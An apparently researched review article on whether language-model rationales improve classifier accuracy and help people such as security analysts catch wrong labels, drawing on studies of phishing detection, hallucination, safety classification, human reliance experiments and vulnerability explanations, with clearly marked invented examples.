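The evidence that reasoning improves overall performance is less consistent. Chegini and colleagues say that reasoning generally raises AUROC, and it did for 7 of the 10 models on hallucination detection. But on safety, AUROC was lower with reasoning for 7 of the 9 models. Accuracy gains on safety were mostly small, and two models became less accurate.

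On some datasets, reasoning improved recall even at a 1% false positive rate. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 research, QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers at the normal threshold, so the threshold did not have to rise much to reach 1%.

With reasoning and the normal threshold, the fine-tuned safety model had a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 15.3%. At those rates, the 100,000 alerts would produce about 15,400 flags, of which 77 would be real attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model's recall was 3.7% with reasoning and 19.8% without, so the team would find 4 attacks with reasoning and 20 without, for the same 100 false alarms. These rates come from chatbot text and would differ for security alerts, but the same calculation applies to any rare threat.

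### How reasoning makes errors confident

A classifier can become more accurate and still do worse under a strict limit on false alarms, because the limit depends on the few harmless items with the highest scores. In this invented example, a detector labels 1,000 harmless emails and 100 phishing emails:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless emails with a score above 0.5 | 100 | 60 |
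| Phishing emails with a score above 0.5 | 80 | 85 |
| Accuracy at the normal threshold | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| Threshold that leaves 10 false alarms | 0.80 | 0.9999 |
| Phishing emails above that threshold | 50 | 20 |

With reasoning, the detector raises fewer false alarms and misses less phishing. But it gives many of the remaining false alarms a score of nearly 1, the same as most of the real phishing. To get down to 10 false alarms, the team has to raise the threshold so far that the detector misses most of the phishing too.

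Chegini and colleagues traced how such scores arise. They stopped the reasoning after each token (a word or piece of a word) and had the model give its label from the text so far. For one harmless prompt, the probability of the label "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% as the reasoning went on. A plausible explanation is that once a model has written that a request sounds dangerous, that sentence serves as further evidence, and the reasoning continues in the same direction.

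They found the same rise on average over many false alarms, but the average had to finish high because they had selected cases where the model ended up giving the wrong label. The spread of scores over all the cases is stronger evidence. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, while without it more of them lay between 0.3 and 0.7. In Siegel and colleagues' word-insertion experiments, models that explained first also tended to be more confident in their labels.

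Reasoning also corrects mistakes. Without reasoning, Llama 3 8B raised false alarms on 1,095 harmless texts. Reasoning removed 705 of these false alarms and added 63 new ones. But the model is nearly certain about many of the remaining errors, so its score no longer helps to find them.

A simple remedy is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. For QwQ-32B on CovidQA, this raised recall at 1% false positives to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. But the average does not always beat both modes. On safety, averaging gave Qwen2.5-32B a recall of 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one set of chatbot prompts, but models still generally did better without reasoning.

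Asking the model how confident it is works less well than using the probabilities behind its labels. When QwQ-32B stated a confidence between 0 and 100, its average recall at 1% false positives on safety was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. With the same prompt, the label probabilities gave 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Models tend to state their confidence in a few round values. If a model writes "95" for 3% of the harmless texts and for most of the harmful ones, no threshold can catch most of the harmful texts and keep false positives at 1%. An analyst who sees "95% confident" in a rationale should not treat it as a precise score.

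### Longer chains and harder cases

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) studied the length of reasoning directly in *ThinknCheck*, whereas switching reasoning on or off gives little evidence about how long it should be. They trained a small model, with 1 billion parameters, to write a short rationale and then label whether a document supports a claim.

They sorted the model's answers to about 29,300 test cases by rationale length, divided them into ten equal groups, and calculated each group's balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy was highest for rationales of medium length and lower for the shortest and longest ones.

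With very short rationales, the model accepted too many claims, often because a claim reused phrases from the document. With very long ones, it made the opposite error and rejected claims that the document supported.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions about science and other academic subjects generally declined as chains of thought got longer, without first rising. The models, especially DeepSeek-R1, also stated lower confidence when they had written more.

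This does not necessarily conflict with the confident errors in *Reasoning's Razor*. *Reasoning's Razor* tracks the probability of a label while the model reasons about a single text, whereas Zeng and colleagues compare the final stated confidence on different questions. A model can grow more certain over a long chain of reasoning and still end up less certain than it was about an easy question.

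Neither study shows that length causes errors. Difficult cases tend to need longer reasoning, and models also get them wrong more often. An invented set of 1,000 emails shows how this can mislead:

| Emails | Short reasoning | Accuracy | Long reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 96% | 100 | 98% |
| Hard | 40 | 60% | 160 | 70% |
| All | 740 | 94% | 260 | 81% |

Longer reasoning is associated with higher accuracy on both easy and hard emails. When the two groups are combined, it appears to lower accuracy by 13 percentage points, because most of the long chains are about hard emails. A team that shortened its detector's reasoning because of the combined figure could make the detector less accurate.

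Rao and colleagues say that length does not cause the pattern they found, since the model writes longer rationales for harder cases that require it to combine more evidence. To measure the effect of length, one would have to give the model the same emails with different limits on its reasoning and compare the labels.

Length can still be a useful warning. If a detector that usually writes four sentences writes forty, the email is probably hard to classify, and the analyst should check it more carefully whether or not longer reasoning causes errors.

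### Training a model to write rationales

*ThinknCheck* also contains one of the largest reported benefits of reasoning. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, while a copy trained on the same cases without rationales reached 57.5%. Some of this difference may be due to a weak comparison, because AlignScore, an older system with about a third as many parameters, reached 70.4% without writing any reasons, and the larger MiniCheck reached 77.4%. On a separate set of scientific claims, the copy without rationales scored 21.7%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. A score that low usually indicates a problem with the output format or the labels, so it is poor evidence for the value of reasoning.

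How the model learned to reason also mattered. Asking the original model to think step by step, without any training, lowered its balanced accuracy from 55.7% to 51.4%. Rao and colleagues trained their model on rationales from GPT-4o-mini, keeping only those that came with the correct label.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested this kind of training on 18 tasks. For each task, they trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on the correct answers alone and another on rationales followed by the answers. They used rationales written by GPT-3.5, again keeping only those that led to the correct answer.

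Training with rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on the four maths tasks. But it lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks, including some that involve sorting short texts into categories. A simple classifier for security work may have more in common with those tasks than with maths. These results come from Llama 2, an old model, but accuracy also fell on some tasks with three other models, and when stronger models wrote the rationales.

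They then replaced each rationale with meaningless placeholders of the same length, and accuracy returned to about the level of the copy trained on answers alone. The losses on these tasks therefore came from the content of the rationales, not their length.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues read 100 cases where the copy with rationales was wrong and the copy without them was right. The reasoning was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and restated the question in 23. The answer failed to match the reasoning in only 2. One news item reported that Sun Microsystems, a computer company, had postponed a conference. The model wrote that the item was about a company's decisions and labelled it "business", but the correct label was "science/technology". A reader could confirm the model's statement in the text and still accept the wrong label.

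Training on rationales can also change how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which researchers call calibration. A common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups by confidence and adds up the gaps:

ECE = sum, over the groups, of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

If a detector gives 100 labels with 90% confidence and 70 are correct, the gap for that group is 0.20. An ECE of 0 means confidence matches accuracy in every group.

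Training on answers alone made calibration much worse, and adding rationales made this effect less severe on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the tasks that improved most, expected calibration error averaged 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with rationales. Calibration also tended to improve on the tasks where accuracy improved. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured confidence. They had each model answer ten times and used the share of answers that agreed as its confidence score. A model that gives only a short answer has little room to vary, so it can repeat the same mistake ten times and get a high score.

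The benefits may not extend to factual questions either. Zeng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a model of the same size trained on 800,000 examples, mostly long chains of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the reasoning model was more accurate (62.6% against 39.4%) and better calibrated (an ECE of 0.217 against 0.411). On FreshQA, a set of factual questions, it was barely more accurate (36.3% against 35.2%) and worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.483 against 0.438).

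The reasoning model also left only 76 questions unanswered across two factual benchmarks, compared with 2,492 for the ordinary model. It was right on 3.7% of the questions that only it attempted. If asked who owns northfield-pay-verify, a detector that behaved the same way would be more likely to make up an answer than to leave the question unanswered.

### What longer rationales mention

Extra length could make the rationale more complete even when it does not improve the label. Siegel and colleagues tested this by giving models instructions that ranged from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". In one arrangement, the model gave its label before it wrote the explanation, so the length of the explanation could not affect the label.

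They also scored their word insertions in another way, treating the explanation as if it were itself a classifier that identifies the words that mattered. Such a classifier has two rates:

true mention rate = words that changed the label and appear in the explanation / all words that changed the label

false mention rate = words that did not change the label but appear in the explanation / all words that did not change the label

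The original counterfactual test measures only how often explanations mention words that affected the label, and ignores how often they mention words that did not. Longer explanations usually raise both rates because they cover more of the input.

Suppose researchers insert 200 words into various emails, one at a time, and 40 of them change the label. These invented results compare a detector's short and long rationales with those of a better detector:

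| Rationales | True mentions | False mentions | Share of mentioned words that mattered | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 of 40 (30%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 60% | 0.33 |
| Long | 28 of 40 (70%) | 64 of 160 (40%) | 30% | 0.24 |
| Better detector | 28 of 40 (70%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 64% | 0.58 |

The long rationales score much better on the original test, but an analyst has to sort through 92 mentioned words to find the 28 that mattered. The phi-CCT, which measures how closely mentions track label changes, falls slightly. Different numbers could make it rise, so length has no fixed effect on this score.

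This explains why, in the study, models that followed instructions seemed more faithful than models that imitated human explanations on one dataset but less faithful on another. Much of the difference came from the length of the human-written examples. Where the examples were short, the imitating models also wrote briefly and had lower rates of both kinds, and where the examples were long, both rates were higher. The two types of model differed mostly in their trade-off between the two rates.

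In the Qwen 2.5 family, which ranges from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, larger models improved on the trade-off by making more true mentions and fewer false ones. Telling a model to write more does not reliably have the same effect.

The best length therefore depends on the reader. Engineers looking for hidden influences may prefer long rationales, since they can test each factor and discard those with no effect. An analyst with two minutes per alert has little use for sixty irrelevant details. A longer rationale might still help in other ways, and Yu and colleagues found that longer reasoning tended to score higher on sufficiency and causal importance.

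### Shortening the reasons for security alerts

Security teams have reason to want shorter rationales, because every additional token takes time and money. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AIDR, a system that sorts alerts by risk and type of threat. AIDR is designed to shorten the reasoning while keeping the steps that matter for the label.

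A language model first writes a full chain of 10 to 15 steps for each training alert. The researchers then calculate how sensitive the probability of the correct label is to small changes in each step. They call this the step's relevance, and use it to define information density:

information density = total relevance of the steps / total length of the steps in tokens

An algorithm picks the steps with the most relevance per token until it reaches a fixed budget, which usually leaves 3 to 5 steps. For an alert about a visit to northfield-pay-verify, it might keep "the domain is two days old" and drop "the connection used port 443", because nearly all web traffic uses that port. The researchers then train smaller models to write these short lists, followed by the label.

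They report 94.2% accuracy for the level of risk and 93.7% for the type of threat, with a gain of 4.1 percentage points over ordinary chain of thought. They also report a 21.6% improvement in the false positive rate. If that improvement is relative, it would lower a 1% rate to about 0.78%, still leaving about 780 false alarms among the 100,000 alerts.

The reported reductions in token use are inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues describe a 68% reduction, but also say that their models use 68% of the tokens of ordinary chain of thought, which would be a 32% reduction. Their list of results gives 29%. The largest figure may refer to the training examples and the others to the finished system. The reported reduction in response time also varies, from 17% to 40.6%. A company planning its costs should probably start from the lower figures.

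Zhao and colleagues treat auditability mainly as leaving a written record. They reject labels without reasons because an analyst would have nothing to review, and argue that a few one-sentence points are easy to interpret. Giving such points is a reasonable minimum, but the formula that selects them does not measure whether an analyst can confirm them. A false point can get a high relevance score if it strongly affects the label. The scores also come from the model that the researchers used to build the training data, so they do not show which reasons affect the finished system's labels.

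The selection could also remove evidence that an analyst needs. Its accuracy condition only guards against a drop in the probability of the correct label, so the selection can leave out facts that count against that label. A model trained on such lists may learn to omit evidence against its own label. Suppose Northfield's own security scanner visits the false payroll page to inspect it, and the system labels the visit a critical attack. The system's three points might be that the domain is new, that it imitates the company's name and that a machine inside the network contacted it. All three are true and quick to check, but they omit the fact the analyst needed, which is that the machine was the scanner.

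## Do rationales help people catch wrong labels?

In most experiments, a rationale makes people more willing to accept a label whether or not it is right. People do better when the rationale points them to something they can check faster than they could work out the label themselves. Few of these experiments concern security work, and most of those that do are small or measure something other than whether people notice errors.

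### When checking is cheaper than starting again

Fok and Weld set out to explain why studies of AI explanations had given mixed results. They use a demanding standard, complementary performance, which requires a person and an AI system together to do better than either does alone. They argue that an explanation helps meet this standard only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the task from scratch.

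Suppose an analyst needs 5 minutes to investigate an email from scratch and 30 seconds to check the detector's reason. The check always reveals an error, and the detector is wrong about 10 of 100 emails. Checking all 100 reasons takes 50 minutes, and investigating the 10 failures takes another 50. The analyst finishes in 100 minutes instead of 500 and is just as accurate. In general, checking saves time if

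time to check < (1 − error rate) × time to solve.

If the check also takes 5 minutes, the analyst might as well ignore the rationale.

Whether a reason passes this test depends on the rule behind the label. Suppose a website removes comments that contain a private phone number, and a model labels a comment "remove" and quotes the number. A moderator can find the number in seconds, and finding it nearly settles the label. If the site also removes comments meant to humiliate someone, the model might write, "The writer wants to humiliate the other user." The moderator then has to read the exchange and decide what the writer meant, which is the same work they would do without the model's reason. Quoting a phrase from the comment helps only a little, because the moderator can confirm that the phrase is there but still has to judge the intent behind it.

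Fok and Weld similarly point out that a sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. Highlighted praise in a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

A small change to the task can also make an explanation of little use. Fok and Weld consider a maze with three exits, where the AI system names the nearest exit and draws the path to it. They expect this to help very little, since the person would still have to find the shortest paths to the other two exits. Drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. By the same logic, an analyst who must choose between "phishing", "spam" and "legitimate" needs to know why the other two labels fit less well.

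They also give two reasons why explanations seldom expose errors. An AI system can make a bad decision for a believable reason. It can also give a wrong reason for a right decision, which may lead the person to reject a correct answer. For example, an analyst who looks for the invented macro in Dana's email and finds no attachment might decide the email is safe. Even an analyst who avoids this mistake has to start the investigation again.

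As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and AI system did not reach complementary performance. In 5, the explanation allowed verification, and they did reach it. In the other 3, they reached it even though the explanation did not allow verification, but the AI system's answer and confidence score had been enough without the explanation. The pattern fits the theory closely. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published, so later experiments are a fairer test.

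### Explanations for predictions that nobody can check

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger experiments on classification, with 320 people recruited online. Half of them judged whether an adult earned more than a certain amount, using details such as age and education. The other half judged whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter of each group got no explanation, and the rest read one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and received feedback after each one.

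GPT-4o's predictions were right about 72% to 76% of the time for income and 67% to 69% for students, so there were plenty of errors to catch. The explanations had no detectable effect on how often people were right (p = 0.44). They did affect reliance, the share of predictions people followed (p = 0.03), but only slightly, explaining about 3% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors. Only the neutral explanations clearly raised reliance above its level with predictions alone. Extremely persuasive explanations raised it less, perhaps because people found them overblown.

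When an AI system is usually right, following it more often ought to improve accuracy. Marusich and colleagues looked into this and found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Invented figures for 100 predictions, 70 of them right, show how the two effects can cancel out:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 60 of 70 | 64 of 70 |
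| Wrong predictions followed | 18 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| All predictions followed | 78 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 72 |

The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main results. The same is true of their finding that fewer people outperformed the AI system when they read a persuasive explanation. The counts were 18 and 19 of 80 for the two persuasive styles, 25 for the neutral style and 24 for the prediction alone. These differences could easily be due to chance.

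The result fits Fok and Weld's theory, because an explanation based on a person's age and education can't establish what that person earned. But it doesn't show whether explanations help when they make the answer easy to verify, since none of these explanations did so.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had already found a similar pattern with older kinds of explanation. In earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI system had been more accurate than the people, so anyone would have done better just by following its advice. Bansal and colleagues therefore used a system about as accurate as their participants. Its advice improved people's decisions on three datasets, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

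### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that a model's answer was correct. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they read from the probabilities behind the answers. These AUROC scores show how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

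| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People who read its ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than chance (0.5). The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

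In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether they opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest versions had about 9 words and gave no reasons. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at recognising wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the versions without reasons, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no difference. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned these openings without regard to the model's confidence, so "I am sure" did not indicate a correct answer.

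Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. This is promising, but the result was simulated from existing responses, and nobody in the experiment used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers had also picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. Hedging barely helped in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, and if a detector's reasoning makes it nearly certain of its wrong labels, wording that matches its confidence will seldom warn people about them.

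People also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. The explanations evidently weren't enough for people to correct the model.

### Sources and contradictions

An explanation could include links that let a reader check it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people. They chose 12 factual questions, each with two possible answers, that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each participant saw eight responses, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. This is how often people agreed with the model:

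| What the response included | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The difference is negative in the first two rows because the questions were misleading, so people often found the wrong answer more believable.

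Explanations raised people's agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, but only because people accepted more right answers. They caught fewer of the wrong ones. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. This gave an accuracy of 52.6%, the best of the four results but only a little better than tossing a coin.

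Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source. When people opened one, they were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they had sources but opened none. They also took about twice as long (2.11 minutes against 1.08). Careful people may be more likely both to open sources and to be right anyway, so this comparison does not show how much opening them helped.

Explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When answers came without sources, adding an explanation reduced the share who said they would from 71.4% to 28.2% for right answers, with a similar drop for wrong answers.

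Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Readers can spot such contradictions without looking anything up. The result comes from only three questions, though, and none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

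### Making mistakes easier to find

How a rationale is presented can also change how much effort it takes to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had students check solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats: ordinary text, steps shown one at a time with matching colours for each number, a layout like a short computer program, or a diagram that linked each number to the results calculated from it. The last three formats also put a summary of the problem beside the solution.

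Each student saw ten solutions, judged whether each was correct, and named the step where any error occurred. These are the results for 125 students:

| Format | Correct judgments | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

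The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any format. The better scores might therefore mean students had become more suspicious. The second column is stronger evidence, since a suspicious student still has to find the wrong step. The diagram raised the score in that column by 19 points.

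Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment reveals little about how often the new formats would lead people to reject correct reasoning. The differences in time between the formats were not statistically significant. The paper prints the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a mistake, although the results of its separate comparisons between formats differ across the three measures.

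Maths suits this approach because each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. A diagram of the reasons for Dana's label could show that the conclusion depends on who owns northfield-pay-verify, but the analyst would still have to look up the owner. Zhou and colleagues also had no group that saw only the answers, so their results show which format helps most, but not whether students needed the reasoning. The 19 students in Zhu and colleagues' study judged maths answers about as well without a justification as with one.

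### Does a correct quotation mean a correct label?

Quotations might be the most practical form of evidence for a label because they are so easy to find in a text. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) illustrates this with a comment that uses a mild swear word to praise a restaurant's barbecue, which a model labels a personal attack. A moderator who hasn't read the comment has no reason to object if the rationale is only that it contains an insulting word, but quoting the whole sentence would make the mistake obvious.

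One study tested how closely correct evidence and correct labels go together. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled samples from five datasets in which people had marked the passages that supported the correct label. The models had to quote their evidence before giving a label. They quoted accurately on most of the datasets, but on long scientific articles, GPT-4 gave no valid quotation in 40% of cases and Gemini gave none in 25%.

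Some results suggest that poor quotations are a good warning of wrong labels. On Wikipedia comments, GPT-4's quotations matched the marked passages well when its label was right (an average F1 of 0.85) and poorly when its label was wrong (0.15). On scientific claims, the scores were 0.76 and 0.11. On health questions, they were 0.37 and 0.29, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result for comments is less encouraging than it first appears. GPT-4 found nearly all of the evidence annotators had marked, whether its label was right (94%) or wrong (92%), but when the label was wrong, most of what it quoted counted as irrelevant. The annotators had marked passages only in comments they considered attacks. When the model called a harmless comment an attack, there was probably no marked passage to miss, and anything it quoted counted as irrelevant. If so, the large share of irrelevant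 quotes is mostly a result of the label being wrong. A moderator also couldn't use that share to spot wrong labels, because nobody has marked the passages in a new comment.

Right evidence also often came with wrong labels, and the reverse. These are the results for GPT-4, with the last column worked out by combining the researchers' counts:

| Dataset | Wrong labels where the model found most of the marked evidence | Right labels where it missed much of the marked evidence |
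|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 26 of 41 (63%) | 72 of 253 (28%) |
| Scientific claims | 38 of 50 (76%) | 55 of 249 (22%) |
| Wikipedia comments | 72 of 77 (94%) | 10 of 223 (4%) |
| Health questions | 11 of 55 (20%) | 106 of 199 (53%) |
| Medical treatments | 8 of 19 (42%) | 39 of 159 (25%) |

The 94% figure for comments probably includes many harmless comments that contain no evidence to find. Reading comprehension is a better guide. When GPT-4 gave a wrong label on that task, it had found most of the evidence nearly two thirds of the time.

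The last column does not always indicate bad evidence, because a document may support the right label in several places. In 150 cases on health questions, GPT-4 had missed much of the marked evidence. When the researchers removed that evidence from the document, GPT-4 still gave the right label in 103 of them.

Elbakian and Carton think it is better for a model to misread the right passage than to miss it, because a person can reinterpret a passage but may never notice one the model left out. This seems sensible for short documents with a clear meaning. But their experiment included no human readers, so it does not show that people would correct the misreadings. If Dana's detector quotes "your salary will arrive late" and calls the email legitimate, an analyst who sees only that quotation has little reason to disagree.

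### Email users and security analysts

*PiMRef* (2025), which describes a phishing detector that draws on a knowledge base, reports the most direct security experiment. Ten people judged ten real emails without help, and another ten judged the same emails with explanations that highlighted who the sender claimed to be and what the message asked the reader to do. The second group was about 13.5 seconds faster per email and significantly more accurate, by about 2.4 standard deviations, an unusually large effect for this kind of study.

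An effect this large in a study of only 20 people may be exaggerated. The first group also saw nothing from the detector, so the detector's label alone might have produced much of the improvement. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, by contrast, everyone saw the prediction and only the explanation varied. A better test of *PiMRef* would compare the label alone with the label and its explanation, and include enough of the detector's mistakes to find out whether people notice them.

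Other phishing studies mostly measured opinions. *APOLLO* (2024) had 20 people rate warnings written by a language model, a warning written by hand, and the standard ones from three web browsers. Every email was phishing, so the study could not measure whether people would recognise a false alarm. In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025), 30 volunteers entered emails of their choice and rated the explanations on a five-point scale. The researchers describe it as a pilot study of whether people find the explanations clear and informative.

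Ratings like these are poor evidence that people can detect errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people rated the justification for each answer. Answers with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 out of 7 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. The explanations raised the ratings by nearly 3 points in both cases. If participants in a phishing study responded the same way, they could give the detector excellent ratings even when its labels were wrong.

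*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a large field study in which employees received simulated phishing emails, some with warnings. Language models did not yet commonly write such warnings. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the group with short warnings and 1,289 for the group with detailed ones. The warnings clearly helped, but the difference between short and detailed ones was not significant. A reader who just has to decide whether to click may need only the label.

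Analysts need reasons more than ordinary employees do, since they have to decide what to do after an alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork at a university's security operations centre, the team that monitors its networks for attacks. Two researchers worked there as analysts and built a language-model assistant to investigate alerts. Other analysts then used it for four months. One of the researchers' questions was whether analysts would close cases based on the assistant's analysis. This kind of fieldwork can show whether analysts trust an assistant enough to close cases, but a separate check is needed to find out whether that trust is justified. Over-reliance on language models was a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a qualitative study of 25 practitioners. This concern is a reason to run controlled experiments with analysts,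 in which researchers know which of the model's labels are wrong.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

A remedy for over-reliance can reduce the number of wrong labels people accept without helping them to recognise those labels. Like v_bal, a fair test has to look at right and wrong labels separately:

discrimination = share of right labels accepted − share of wrong labels accepted

Suppose a detector labels 90 of 100 emails correctly, and an analyst accepts every label. After a warning that the detector makes mistakes, the analyst rejects a fifth of the labels at random. The analyst catches 2 of the 10 wrong labels but also rejects 18 right ones, so the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 74. Discrimination stays at 0 because the analyst is no more likely to reject a wrong label than a right one.

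By this standard, the experiments give different answers:

| Change | Right answers | Wrong answers | Did discrimination improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an explanation (Marusich and colleagues) | Followed more often | Followed more often | No sign of it |
| Adding an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Agreement up 11.0 points | Agreement up 4.6 points | Perhaps slightly |
| Adding sources without an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Agreement up 6.2 points | Agreement down 10.0 points | Yes |
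| Contradictions in the explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Not tested | Agreement down 13.6 points | Unknown |
| Wording that matches the model's confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Yes, in a simulation |
| Interactive formats (Zhou and colleagues) | Too few to tell | More errors located | Probably, for maths |

Marusich and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve people's reliance on a language model. Other interventions in that experiment could reduce over-reliance but made people slower.

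Fok and Weld object to judging people's reliance on a model by outcomes alone. If an analyst is right 60% of the time and a detector 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for the analyst to follow the detector, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would judge the decision to follow it by whether the detector was more likely than the analyst to be right, given what the analyst knew at the time. On this view, someone who can't tell a model's good labels from its bad ones should follow either the model or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate, and a rationale is useful only if it gives them a reason to do otherwise in a particular case.

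They also mention a design in which the system presents evidence for and against several labels and leaves the decision to the reader. This takes the reader more effort, and the system still has to find the evidence. But that evidence could at least include the fact missing from the alert about the false payroll page, that the visiting machine was Northfield's own scanner.

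## When a model calls code vulnerable, is its stated reason right?

Researchers can check a model's reasons for a verdict on code more directly than its reasons for a verdict on an email, because someone has often fixed the code since, and the fix, or patch, shows which lines were at fault. Two public catalogues, CVE and CWE, describe individual known vulnerabilities and the types of defect behind them, such as reading past the end of a piece of memory. Researchers can compare both the model's verdict and its stated reason with these records and the program itself.

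Researchers can also use the patch to compare a model's answers on the old and new versions of a function. A model that recognizes the defect should flag the old version, name the right cause, and accept the new version, while one that reacts to the general look of the code will probably flag both.

This reference covers only the defect that someone found and fixed. If a function contains another defect that nobody has reported, a model that names it will look wrong.

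### A correct verdict that leads to the wrong repair

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one branch of a C function, `strncpy`, which copies text up to a set number of characters, reads memory outside the data it should copy. The function also calls `sprintf`, which writes formatted text without checking that it fits.

The model correctly called the function vulnerable, but it blamed `sprintf`. It described the `strncpy` call as partial protection and good practice. The explanation is convincing because `sprintf` often causes security problems, and anyone who checks will find the call in the code.

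A developer who believed the explanation would rewrite the `sprintf` call, leave `strncpy` alone and close the report. The project would then list the vulnerability as fixed, though attackers could still exploit it.

### How often is the cause wrong?

To measure this on a larger scale, Lu and colleagues needed a reliable account of the cause of each vulnerability. They produced these accounts in three steps:

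1. GPT-5 read the CVE entry, the code changes, the developers' discussions and any screenshots, and wrote a short explanation of the cause. It marked 94 cases as unresolved.
2. Two of the researchers reviewed those 94 cases. They settled 14 and dropped the other 80 for lack of evidence.
3. The same kind of human check followed for 100 randomly chosen cases that GPT-5 had marked as resolved. Two researchers worked out each cause without seeing GPT-5's version, and they agreed with it in all 100.

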